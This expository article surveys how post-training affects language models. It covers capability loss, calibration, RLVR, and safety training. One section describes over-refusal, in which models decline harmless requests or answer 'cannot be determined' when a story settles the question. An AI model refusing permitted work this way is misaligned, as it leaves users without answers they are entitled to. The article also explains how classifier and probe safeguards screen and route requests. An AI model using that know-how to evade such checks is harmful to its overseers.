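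The biggest losses were in languages other than English. Llama's multilingual score fell by up to 29.4% after fine-tuning, and DPO lowered some models' scores by about 9%, while Gemma's hardly changed. A developer who checked only knowledge might miss such a loss, as the earlier example of the 80-billion-weight Qwen model shows. Knowledge and skills did decline in other models, by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, mostly because of lower scores in mathematics and programming. Larger models did not consistently lose less than small ones, except in the accuracy of their citations.

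Some of these changes are hard to count as losses. A law firm may want shorter answers with fewer emojis. Gemma's willingness to attempt a task with missing information fell by 54.9%, but declining to answer can be the right response to an incomplete document. Since the overall average includes both style and willingness, a 12.66% loss on CapTrack doesn't mean a model has lost an eighth of its ability.

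On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, fine-tuning improved the 8-billion-weight Llama model by 9.6%. Four other models gained only 1.2 to 3.2%, the 70-billion-weight Llama model did not change, and the 80-billion-weight Qwen model got slightly worse. DPO did better than fine-tuning for five of the seven models and damaged other abilities less. On a medical test of whether a passage describes a cause or only a correlation, fine-tuning did better than DPO for every model, and the medical fine-tuning data included that kind of task. Fine-tuning seems to be worth the greater damage to other abilities mainly when a developer has examples of the exact task the model will perform.

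Applying DPO after fine-tuning reversed some of the losses. Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of the main points went from 14.1% below the original model to 4.8% above it. This quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning changed the model's behavior more than it erased the underlying ability.

### Information that does not reach the answer

Laubrock's study, which is relevant to this distinction between ability and habit, compared answers with internal states in six base models and their post-trained versions. In one task, the models had to tell whether a person or an AI had written German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries.

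Simple accuracy would have been of little use, because many models gave almost every text the same answer. Laubrock instead gave each text a score, the log probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human", and calculated how well the scores separated the two kinds of text:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. The function z converts this chance into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An AUC of 50% gives a d′ of 0, 76% gives 1, and 92% gives 2. A negative d′ means the model tends to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A general bias towards "human" lowers every score equally, so it doesn't affect d′.

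A linear probe takes the numbers in the internal state at one position in the prompt, h₁, h₂ and so on, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

probe score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Laubrock fitted the weights on texts with known authors and tested the probe on others. The probe's typical d′ was 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' own answers often scored near 0, and several scores were negative, including −1.01 for the post-trained Qwen3 8B on the newspaper segments.

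The probes show only that information about who wrote a text was available at the point where the model produced its answer. Even a good probe result doesn't mean that the model identified the writer, since a classifier that only counted words did as well as the probes or better.

When both versions of a model were given the same prompt, post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A model at chance ranks an AI text above a human text 50% of the time, and a drop of 0.34 would lower that to 40.5%. The average drop across three wordings of the prompt was 0.29, but d′ fell with every wording in only eight of the 18 comparisons. The evidence for a decline is therefore stronger for the models as a group than for any one of them.

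Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The table gives d′ for the answers. The highest possible value was 4.54, and the probes reached it in every base model:

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
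| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |

The base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 seem to have largely ignored the word "not" and answered according to whether the city and country matched. Fine-tuning corrected this. The base version of OLMo 3 did not have this problem, and the model did slightly worse after fine-tuning.

To find where in the network the change happened, Laubrock then copied internal states from one version of a model into the other. From about the middle layer upwards, copying the states of the text changed little, while copying the states after it, where the prompt asks for an answer, reproduced much or all of the difference. Post-training had mainly changed how the model used the text to form an answer. In some models, the states of the text also mattered in the lower layers. For OLMo 2, copying the states of the negated statement alone reproduced 82% of the improvement at layer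 12. In four of the six model families, linear probes could also read less information at the answer position after post-training, for at least one kind of text.

The content of the fine-tuning data may explain why the two tasks moved in opposite directions. OLMo 2's data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, and Laubrock found none that asked who wrote a text. To test this explanation, Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labeled judgments of who wrote a news article. Adding these judgments raised d′ from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and from −0.12 to 1.39 on the textbook summaries. It lowered d′ from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chat messages, because the features that distinguish AI news from human news don't distinguish chat messages in the same way.

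A small set of examples can therefore improve a judgment on one kind of text and reverse it on another. But training without the extra examples did not reproduce the decline seen in the official OLMo 2 assistant, so the cause of that decline is still unknown.

Information that never reaches a model's answer is of little help to its users, but better prompting recovers part of it. With 16 labeled examples in the prompt, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chat messages, for both base and post-trained models. The post-trained models still scored lower than the base models. A post-trained model that scores low may therefore still have the information, even if ordinary changes to the prompt don't recover it.

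### Overconfidence and sameness

Post-training harms calibration more consistently than accuracy. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven base models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families with the assistants their developers made from them. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with up to ten options per question, accuracy changed by at most 3 points. The expected calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model, rose from 0.02–0.07 in the base models to 0.33–0.66 in the assistants. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% with no comparable gain in accuracy.

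This is unsurprising given the training objectives. Pretraining rewards a model for assigning probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs, so an answer that is right 60% of the time should get a probability of 60%. RLHF rewards the model for giving the preferred answer. In the earlier example, it raised a probability from 60% to 92% without any new evidence that the answer was right.

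Supervised fine-tuning can have a similar effect. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the same examples 16 times. After the first pass, the loss on examples outside the training set rose, but people liked the answers better. Loss is high when a model gives low probability to what a person wrote, so this pattern is consistent with answers improving while the model's probabilities become less accurate. Hu and colleagues compared only base models and finished assistants, so their results don't show how much each stage contributed.

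Laubrock found a related change in how models use a stated probability. Some prompts mentioned that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and others that 80% did. For an ideal judge who took these figures at face value, the log-odds of "AI" would rise by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77

The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models overreacted to the same information, with log-odds rising by 3.67 to 10.93. When the human share was named first, the effect in one of these models fell by roughly half but did not disappear.

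OpenAI had told its contractors to reward admissions of uncertainty, and InstructGPT learned to hedge too much. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately. An assistant's wording can therefore sound doubtful while its token probabilities are close to certainty, which is another reason to measure both.

Overconfidence also makes a model's answers more alike. Someone who asks an assistant for a café name ten times may get the same few suggestions. On NoveltyBench, which tests how many different and useful ideas a model produces, Hu and colleagues found that the Gemma 3 12B assistant gave more useful but less varied answers than the base model. This lack of variety also weakens methods that sample many answers and take a vote. If the model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer, most of the samples will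 repeat it.

A model with sharper probabilities can still do better at some tasks. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers in groups of people, the assistant scored 18.2 and the base model 7.7. Predicting what many people would say requires variety, but it also requires understanding the task.

### Remedies and what they cost

Mixing in other data has been tried the longest, but the results depend on the kind of data. Pretraining text restored much of what InstructGPT had lost. Thede and colleagues instead tried general instruction examples, both in place of the legal material and alongside it, and found that some abilities held up better and others worse. This may be because general instruction examples also teach a new way of answering, which can replace the model's existing habits just as legal examples can. Pretraining text doesn't have this effect.

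Penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point protects it only on the material where the penalty applies, and a strong penalty also blocks learning. OpenAI's experiments with β, which sets the penalty's strength, showed both problems. DPO's built-in comparison with the starting model may explain why DPO did less damage than fine-tuning in CapTrack, although Thede and colleagues did not test DPO without that comparison.

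Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the size of the change instead. It leaves a table of weights W as it is and adds a correction, BA, the product of two narrow tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In tests on models with 8 to 14 billion weights, a lower rank preserved more of the old abilities, but the models learned less law. Lowering the learning rate had the same effects. Even a small correction can do harm. In Laubrock's training study, LoRA with rank 16 made the judgments of chat messages worse than chance.

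Weight averaging needs no further training. It combines the weights from before and after a training step:

θ = (1 − λ) × θ_before + λ × θ_after

With λ = 0 the result is the earlier model, and with λ = 1 the later one. Thede and colleagues averaged their legal models with the original assistants and found the same trade-off as with LoRA. The more weight they gave to the legal model, the more law the mixture knew and the more of its other abilities it lost. Hu and colleagues averaged base models with assistants and found mixtures that beat both parents on some tests. These are some of their results, with accuracy in percent:

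| Model | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval (instructions) | Hardest MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B base | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B assistant | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 40.7 | 38.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B base | 49.4 | 0.04 | 20.3 | 24.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B assistant | 47.8 | 0.48 | 80.6 | 63.1 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.5 | 51.9 | 0.22 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
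| Mixture, λ = 0.8 | 50.6 | 0.31 | 75.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 32.7 | 0.06 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B assistant | 37.7 | 0.19 | 73.0 | 19.9 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.9 | 37.7 | 0.06 | 39.2 | 15.3 |

The gains on MMLU-Pro are unlikely to be due to chance. The test has about 12,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of less than half a point, and all nine mixtures of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma that Hu and colleagues made with their main method scored higher than both parent models. But the questions came with five solved examples, a format that suits base models, so some of the gain may come from handling the format better rather than using knowledge better.

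The last two columns help explain why the two studies seem to disagree. For the 12-billion-weight Gemma, the mixture that scored highest on MMLU-Pro kept only 37% of the assistant's gain on IFEval and 57% of its gain in mathematics. Following instructions is the main new skill an assistant learns, so this mixture shows the same trade-off between old and new abilities that CapTrack found. Llama 3.1 8B lost about half of its gain on IFEval even when the mixture was 90% assistant.

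The mixture of the 27-billion-weight Gemma at λ = 0.8 is the exception. It beat both models it was made from on MMLU-Pro while keeping 92% of the gain on IFEval and 97% of the gain in mathematics. It still scored 5 points below the assistant on IFEval, but many developers would accept that trade-off.

The choice of parent models probably explains part of the remaining difference. A base model is better calibrated than its assistant and sometimes knows more, while the assistant is better at mathematics and following instructions, so a mixture can benefit from both. In CapTrack, both parents were assistants, and the legal one was mostly worse outside its field, so averaging could do little except undo some of its training. CapTrack also does not measure calibration error, where Hu and colleagues found their most consistent gains.

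Differences in the averaging method are a less likely cause, because both teams tried several, including plain averaging, and each got much the same pattern from all of them. Model size may matter more, since the gains in the Gemma family grew with size, and Thede and colleagues averaged only models with 8 to 14 billion weights. Running the full CapTrack suite on the large Gemma mixture would show whether it also kept its multilingual ability, its handling of long conversations and its other assistant behaviors.

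Averaging can also reduce safety, which none of these columns measures. For Gemma 3 12B, a safety score based on toxic language fell from 86.4 for the assistant to 58.2 for a mixture that was 90% assistant. The base model scored 43.2. A developer would have to repeat the safety tests, and probably some of the safety training, before releasing a mixture.

Where calibration is the only problem, temperature scaling is a simpler correction. It divides the scores of the possible answers by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of questions with known answers. This leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so it can't improve accuracy, and Hu and colleagues point out that it needs labeled questions for each task. Unlike averaging, it doesn't require access to the weights, but it does require the answer probabilities, which a provider may withhold.

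## Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Preference training moves a model towards answers that people like. In mathematics and programming, software can check whether an answer is right, so developers can reward the model directly for correct answers. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), makes a model much more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems it previously could not solve at all.

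### The training loop

For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used version of the method, turns these rewards into an advantage for each answer:

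advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to raise

average of [advantage × ln π(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y. The correct answers become more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model then writes new answers with the updated weights, and the cycle repeats.

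If all eight answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, so GRPO has no differences to use and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round. This happens 43% of the time for a problem the model solves once in ten attempts, and 99% of the time for one it solves once in a thousand. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound proof.

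### How a better model can solve fewer problems

On a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves problem A half the time and problem B one time in ten. After RLVR, it solves A 95% of the time and never solves B.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on A | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Success rate on B | 0.10 | 0 |
| Pass@1 | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| Pass@20 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

With 20 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of solving B. More attempts don't help the trained model with B. The trained model is slightly ahead with two attempts per problem (0.50 to 0.47), and the base model is ahead with three or more.

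Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in many published models. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 8B, before and after RLVR. They used six sets of math problems and drew up to 128 or 1,024 answers to each problem, depending on the test. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of math and science problems, the base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Programming problems and questions about images showed the same pattern, although the starting models there had already had some post-training.

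Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others. The scores are percentages:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
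| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Chance would not easily explain the drop in pass@256 from 69.1 to 63.9, most of which came after step 150. The first 150 steps raised pass@1 on new problems by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4.

In two comparisons, the trained model solved fewer problems than its starting model, and nearly all of them were problems the starting model had also solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one batch of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

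Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k, which makes sense because a teacher can supply solutions that the student would never have written.

### Longer training and lucky answers

ProRL (2025), a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, suggested that earlier experiments like these had often covered a single domain and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL found new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. In Yue and colleagues' run, more training made pass@256 worse, but that run covered only mathematics,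 so it doesn't test whether more varied training would help.

Wen and colleagues object that at large k, a model can reach the right answer by luck. Even on the AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once. They therefore used CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning behind it (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. A smaller reasoning model judged the reasoning several times for each attempt.

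They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. Its advantage was much less clear on the easier MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

Luck probably explains part of the crossing in mathematics, but it can't explain much of it in programming, where an answer has to pass a whole set of tests. Yue and colleagues also manually checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, the base model produced at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four. The sample is small, but the base model clearly wasn't only guessing.

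### Gains and losses in the same run

A falling pass@k can hide newly solved problems if the model loses others at the same time. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable early in training, but the trained model stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved.

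Some of the apparent gains may be chance, because a model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time still has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed, pushing it away from those wrong answers. They had to change the usual calculation, which would have ignored such problems. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. It tended to fall when they trained the model only on problems it already solved more often.

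A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts already counts as solved at k = 256, since 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ is almost exactly 1. Making the model more reliable on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on the two difficult tests rose from 37.3 to 37.7, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

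Chen and colleagues' method skips most problems that the model already solves. On MATH-500, GRPO raised pass@1 from 64.5 to 77.5 but lowered pass@256 from 96.2 to 93.0, while their method reached 75.6 on pass@1 and 96.6 on pass@256. RLVR therefore doesn't have to reduce breadth. There is less evidence that the method adds much breadth, since pass@256 rose by 0.4 points or less on three of four tests, and the 10-point gain on the fourth, AIME 2025, amounts to three problems.

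Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked at where the lost solutions go. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 4, 5, 7 and 9 to make 24. A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers could measure what share of them a model found in 320 attempts. These are their results, in percent, for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights:

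| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| Step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| Step 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| Step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

The final checkpoint solves more problems than the base model, even with 256 attempts, but it has lost two-thirds of the breadth it had at step 50. Researchers who measure from different starting points could therefore reach opposite conclusions. The base model wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format, so much of the early gain may come from learning the format.

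The model had stopped beginning most of the solutions it lost. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their opening, such as "4 ×", and supplied openings that the final model rarely chose. This raised its success rate on solutions with those openings from 1.8% to 21.2%. The checkpoint from step 50 reached only 11.3% with the same help, so training had made the model better at finishing these solutions but less likely to begin them. Averaging the weights of the final model's last layers with those from step 50 gave a 37% increase in the share of solutions found, without lowering pass@1.

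### Problems just out of reach

With public models, nobody outside the developer knows exactly what the base model was trained on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining small models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RLVR on problems of that length improved pass@1 on them, but never pass@128. When they instead ran RLVR on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and also on ones with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. An answer counted only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the result.

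The gain also depended on what the model had seen in pretraining. After RLVR, the model could apply a skill from one kind of story, such as animals in a zoo, to another, such as teachers in a school, if the second kind made up at least 1% of the pretraining text, but not if it made up only 0.1%.

Reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve long problems by making it more reliable at the kinds of steps it already knows. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps in a solution. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 40-step solution about once in 7,500 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in eight. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) rises from 3% to nearly 100%.

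Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested three small language models and found that some could carry out every step separately but didn't improve under RLVR, because they never wrote a complete solution that training could reward. A modest amount of training on complete solutions fixed this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a similar approach, in which a teacher guided the model on problems near the limit of what it could solve before reinforcement learning began. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. In both studies, part of what the models learned came from outside reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the gains.

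*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models that made little progress on programming tasks for a long time and then improved abruptly. It interprets the abrupt improvement as the discovery of new procedures. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because training can also cause a sudden improvement by making a rare correct answer common.

### Defining elicitation and creation

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that researchers should stop treating fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. They define a model's "accessible support" as the behaviors it can practically produce with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Training is elicitation if it makes those behaviors more likely and creation if it adds new ones. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either.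 For example, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can create an ability, and reinforcement learning may only elicit one.

Large gains can still be elicitation, because training can take a model from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding by raising the probability of an answer it could already give. As in RLHF, the optimal probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the model starts out giving a correct answer 0.1% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and the rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 0.2, the wrong answer is still about three times as likely as the correct one. With β = 0.1, the correct answer is about 44 times as likely as the wrong one.

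Li and Liu distinguish four situations. A model may already produce a behavior reliably, or produce it rarely but often enough to appear if the model is sampled many times. In both cases, training only needs to change the probabilities. Other behaviors depend on a long series of unlikely steps, and reaching them may take search, tools or rewards for partial progress. The rest are out of reach until the model gets new information.

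The distinction between creating an ability and eliciting one is useful, but where the line falls depends on how many answers an evaluator samples. Language models give almost every possible text some probability above zero, so almost any behavior will appear with enough attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who draws 100 answers will probably miss the solution (a 95% chance), and one who draws 10,000 will almost certainly find it. If training then makes the solution common, the first evaluator would report that training created the ability, and the second that training elicited it. Even 256 failures in a row show only that the success rate is probably below about 1.2%.

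Li and Liu acknowledge that their concept has no single correct measure and depends on the model, the sampling method, the grader and the budget. An evaluator who fixes all of these in advance can still measure it and report, for example, that "the base model did not solve this problem in 1,000 attempts with this prompt". The prompt matters because adding a few solved examples could let the base model solve some problems it otherwise would not. Yue and colleagues deliberately left such examples out.

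Qu proposes estimating pass@k before training at the largest practical k, checking some of the correct answers for lucky guesses, and testing each step of a reference solution separately. If the model already finds complete solutions, RLVR should mainly make it more reliable. If it can do the steps but not combine them, it may need examples or rewards for partial progress. If it can't do the steps, it probably needs more training data first.

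Choosing the steps is difficult because a real problem may have several quite different solutions. Complete solutions do seem to be informative. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints of models with 1 and 4 billion weights, and found that a checkpoint's pass@k before this training predicted how well the training would work.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

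RLVR can narrow the range of solutions a model tries, but it often harms unrelated abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using both methods with dozens of settings. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp losses elsewhere.

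Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning favors those close to what the model already does. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 30% of the time. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answer and keeps the other two in proportion, the model gives them 86% and 14% of the time, a reverse KL divergence of only 0.36 from the starting model. If the fine-tuning examples all contain the second answer, the model moves towards giving it 100% of the time, a divergence of 2.30. Both models are always right, but the fine-tuned one has changed much more.

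Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning reaches the solution that diverges least from the original model among those that are always correct. They found that the forward KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. This divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models. In a toy experiment with images of digits, it explained 96%, while the size of the change in the weights explained 34 to 58%.

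Learning from the model's own answers seems to keep the divergence small. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods that used either the model's own answers or supplied ones, with or without penalties for wrong answers. Models trained on their own answers forgot less, and the penalties made little difference. But reinforcement learning isn't essential, because in the toy experiment a model fine-tuned on labels chosen to minimize the divergence forgot even less.

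Later work questions whether this explanation is complete. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) studied the same size of Qwen model on science questions and found that KL divergence did not fully predict forgetting. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind the old abilities, but the model learned the new task more slowly. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) blames the larger weight changes that fine-tuning makes, which is hard to reconcile with the weak link Shenfeld and colleagues found between weight changes and forgetting. In a simplified mathematical model, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that fine-tuning can cause less forgetting when the starting model strongly favors one kind of answer, while reinforcement learning does better when there are several kinds.

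On Countdown, Zhou and Li's model nearly stopped using many of its rarer correct solutions. A model that stayed as close as possible to its starting point would have kept them in their original proportions. Reinforcement learning can therefore preserve general knowledge and instruction following while reducing the variety of solutions on the task used for training.

### One answer or thousands

A user who asks a question once should benefit from RLVR whichever view is right. In the two-problem example, the trained model answers correctly 47.5% of the time, compared with 30% for the base model. If RLVR only makes existing ability reliable, the user should see the largest gains on problems the base model solved occasionally, and hardly any on problems it never solved. If RLVR also creates ability, some longer or harder problems should become solvable too.

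The two views have different implications for an evaluator who can draw and check thousands of answers. If RLVR only elicits abilities the base model already has, the base model's results at large k are an upper limit, and the trained model may fall below it. An evaluator who tested only the trained model could then miss solutions that an earlier checkpoint would have found. If RLVR creates new abilities, the trained model may solve problems that the base model failed thousands of times.

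The experiments give reasons to expect both effects, so an evaluator who wants to know the most a developer's models can do should test both versions and count every problem that either one solves. In Yue and colleagues' batch of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, and together they solved 24 different problems.

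## Safety training and the safeguards around a model

A developer can guard against misuse by training the model or by adding safeguards around it. Safety training changes the weights so that the model declines dangerous requests. Other safeguards leave the weights unchanged. They include software that checks requests and responses, standing instructions that steer the answers, and routing rules that send some requests to a different model. Safety training can reduce the model's abilities, while the other safeguards mostly control who can use those abilities.

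### The safety tax

The safety tax is the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training, and is one part of the wider alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning models safer, defines it from the model's reasoning performance J:

change = J(after safety training) − J(before)

If the change is negative, its size is the tax; otherwise there is no tax. The result depends on which tests J includes. For example, Apertus 8B's charter training came with a tax on MATH-500 but not on the average of 37 tests.

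The term comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of models trained first to reason and then to be safe. The first stage improved reasoning but made the model less safe, much as the distilled reasoning models in Zhao and colleagues' tests refused fewer harmful requests. The second stage restored safety but weakened reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the study used two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. With only two sets, other differences between them could partly explain this result.

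Safety training probably weakens reasoning because both skills depend on the same weights. A method called RPSA therefore freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning while the model learns to be safe. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists RPSA alongside methods that change the training examples instead. One project had an existing reasoning model write the safety examples and then filtered them for quality. Another found that safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability.

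Researchers disagree about whether some loss always remains. The 2025 survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and reports that the remedies known at the time still left a slight one. *SAVeR²* defines the tax in a way that allows it to be zero, and its training method aims for that. The model first learns from examples that reason about safety. The researchers then train it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, using several rewards that software can check. They select requests of moderate difficulty because the model's answers to these earn different rewards, which GRPO needs in order to learn. A smaller tax is plausible, since reinforcement learning tends to damage unrelated abilities less than fine-tuning does. Showing that the tax is zero would take a wide range of tests, since a model could keep its math score and get worse at something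 else.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as a question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. If a model refuses a share r of a test's questions and answers a share a of the rest correctly, its score is

score = (1 − r) × a

A model that gets 80% right when it answers will score 72% if it refuses one question in ten. In practice the refusals cluster in sensitive subjects, so a biology score may drop sharply while a history score stays the same.

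Too much caution can also look like a wrong answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes results on BBQ, a test of social bias. Each question concerns people in a short story. In one version the story doesn't reveal the answer, and the model should say so. In the other version it does. Accuracy is in percent:

| Model | Story gives the answer | Story does not give the answer |
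|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 84.5 | 99.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 72.1 | 99.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 88.1 | 97.5 |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 rarely guessed when the story left the answer open, but they often answered "cannot be determined" when the story had settled it. Such answers made up almost all of their errors in the first column, so Opus 4.8's lower score there does not by itself show that it reads much less well than Sonnet 4.6.

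Fable 5 had a higher refusal rate than other recent Claude models on a test of political even-handedness. But most of the responses that graders counted as refusals were partial answers, such as a brief outline of a one-sided essay followed by counterarguments.

### One set of weights, two configurations

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 with identical weights. Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of vetted organizations, initially ones that defend important software. Fable 5 was for general use and had additional safeguards. Any real difference between their scores must therefore come from the safeguards rather than a safety tax.

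Fable 5's new safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, or building frontier AI models. For cybersecurity, a probe first screens all traffic by reading the model's internal states. Suspicious traffic goes to a second language model, and its result and the probe's together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

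Anthropic's website and apps send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

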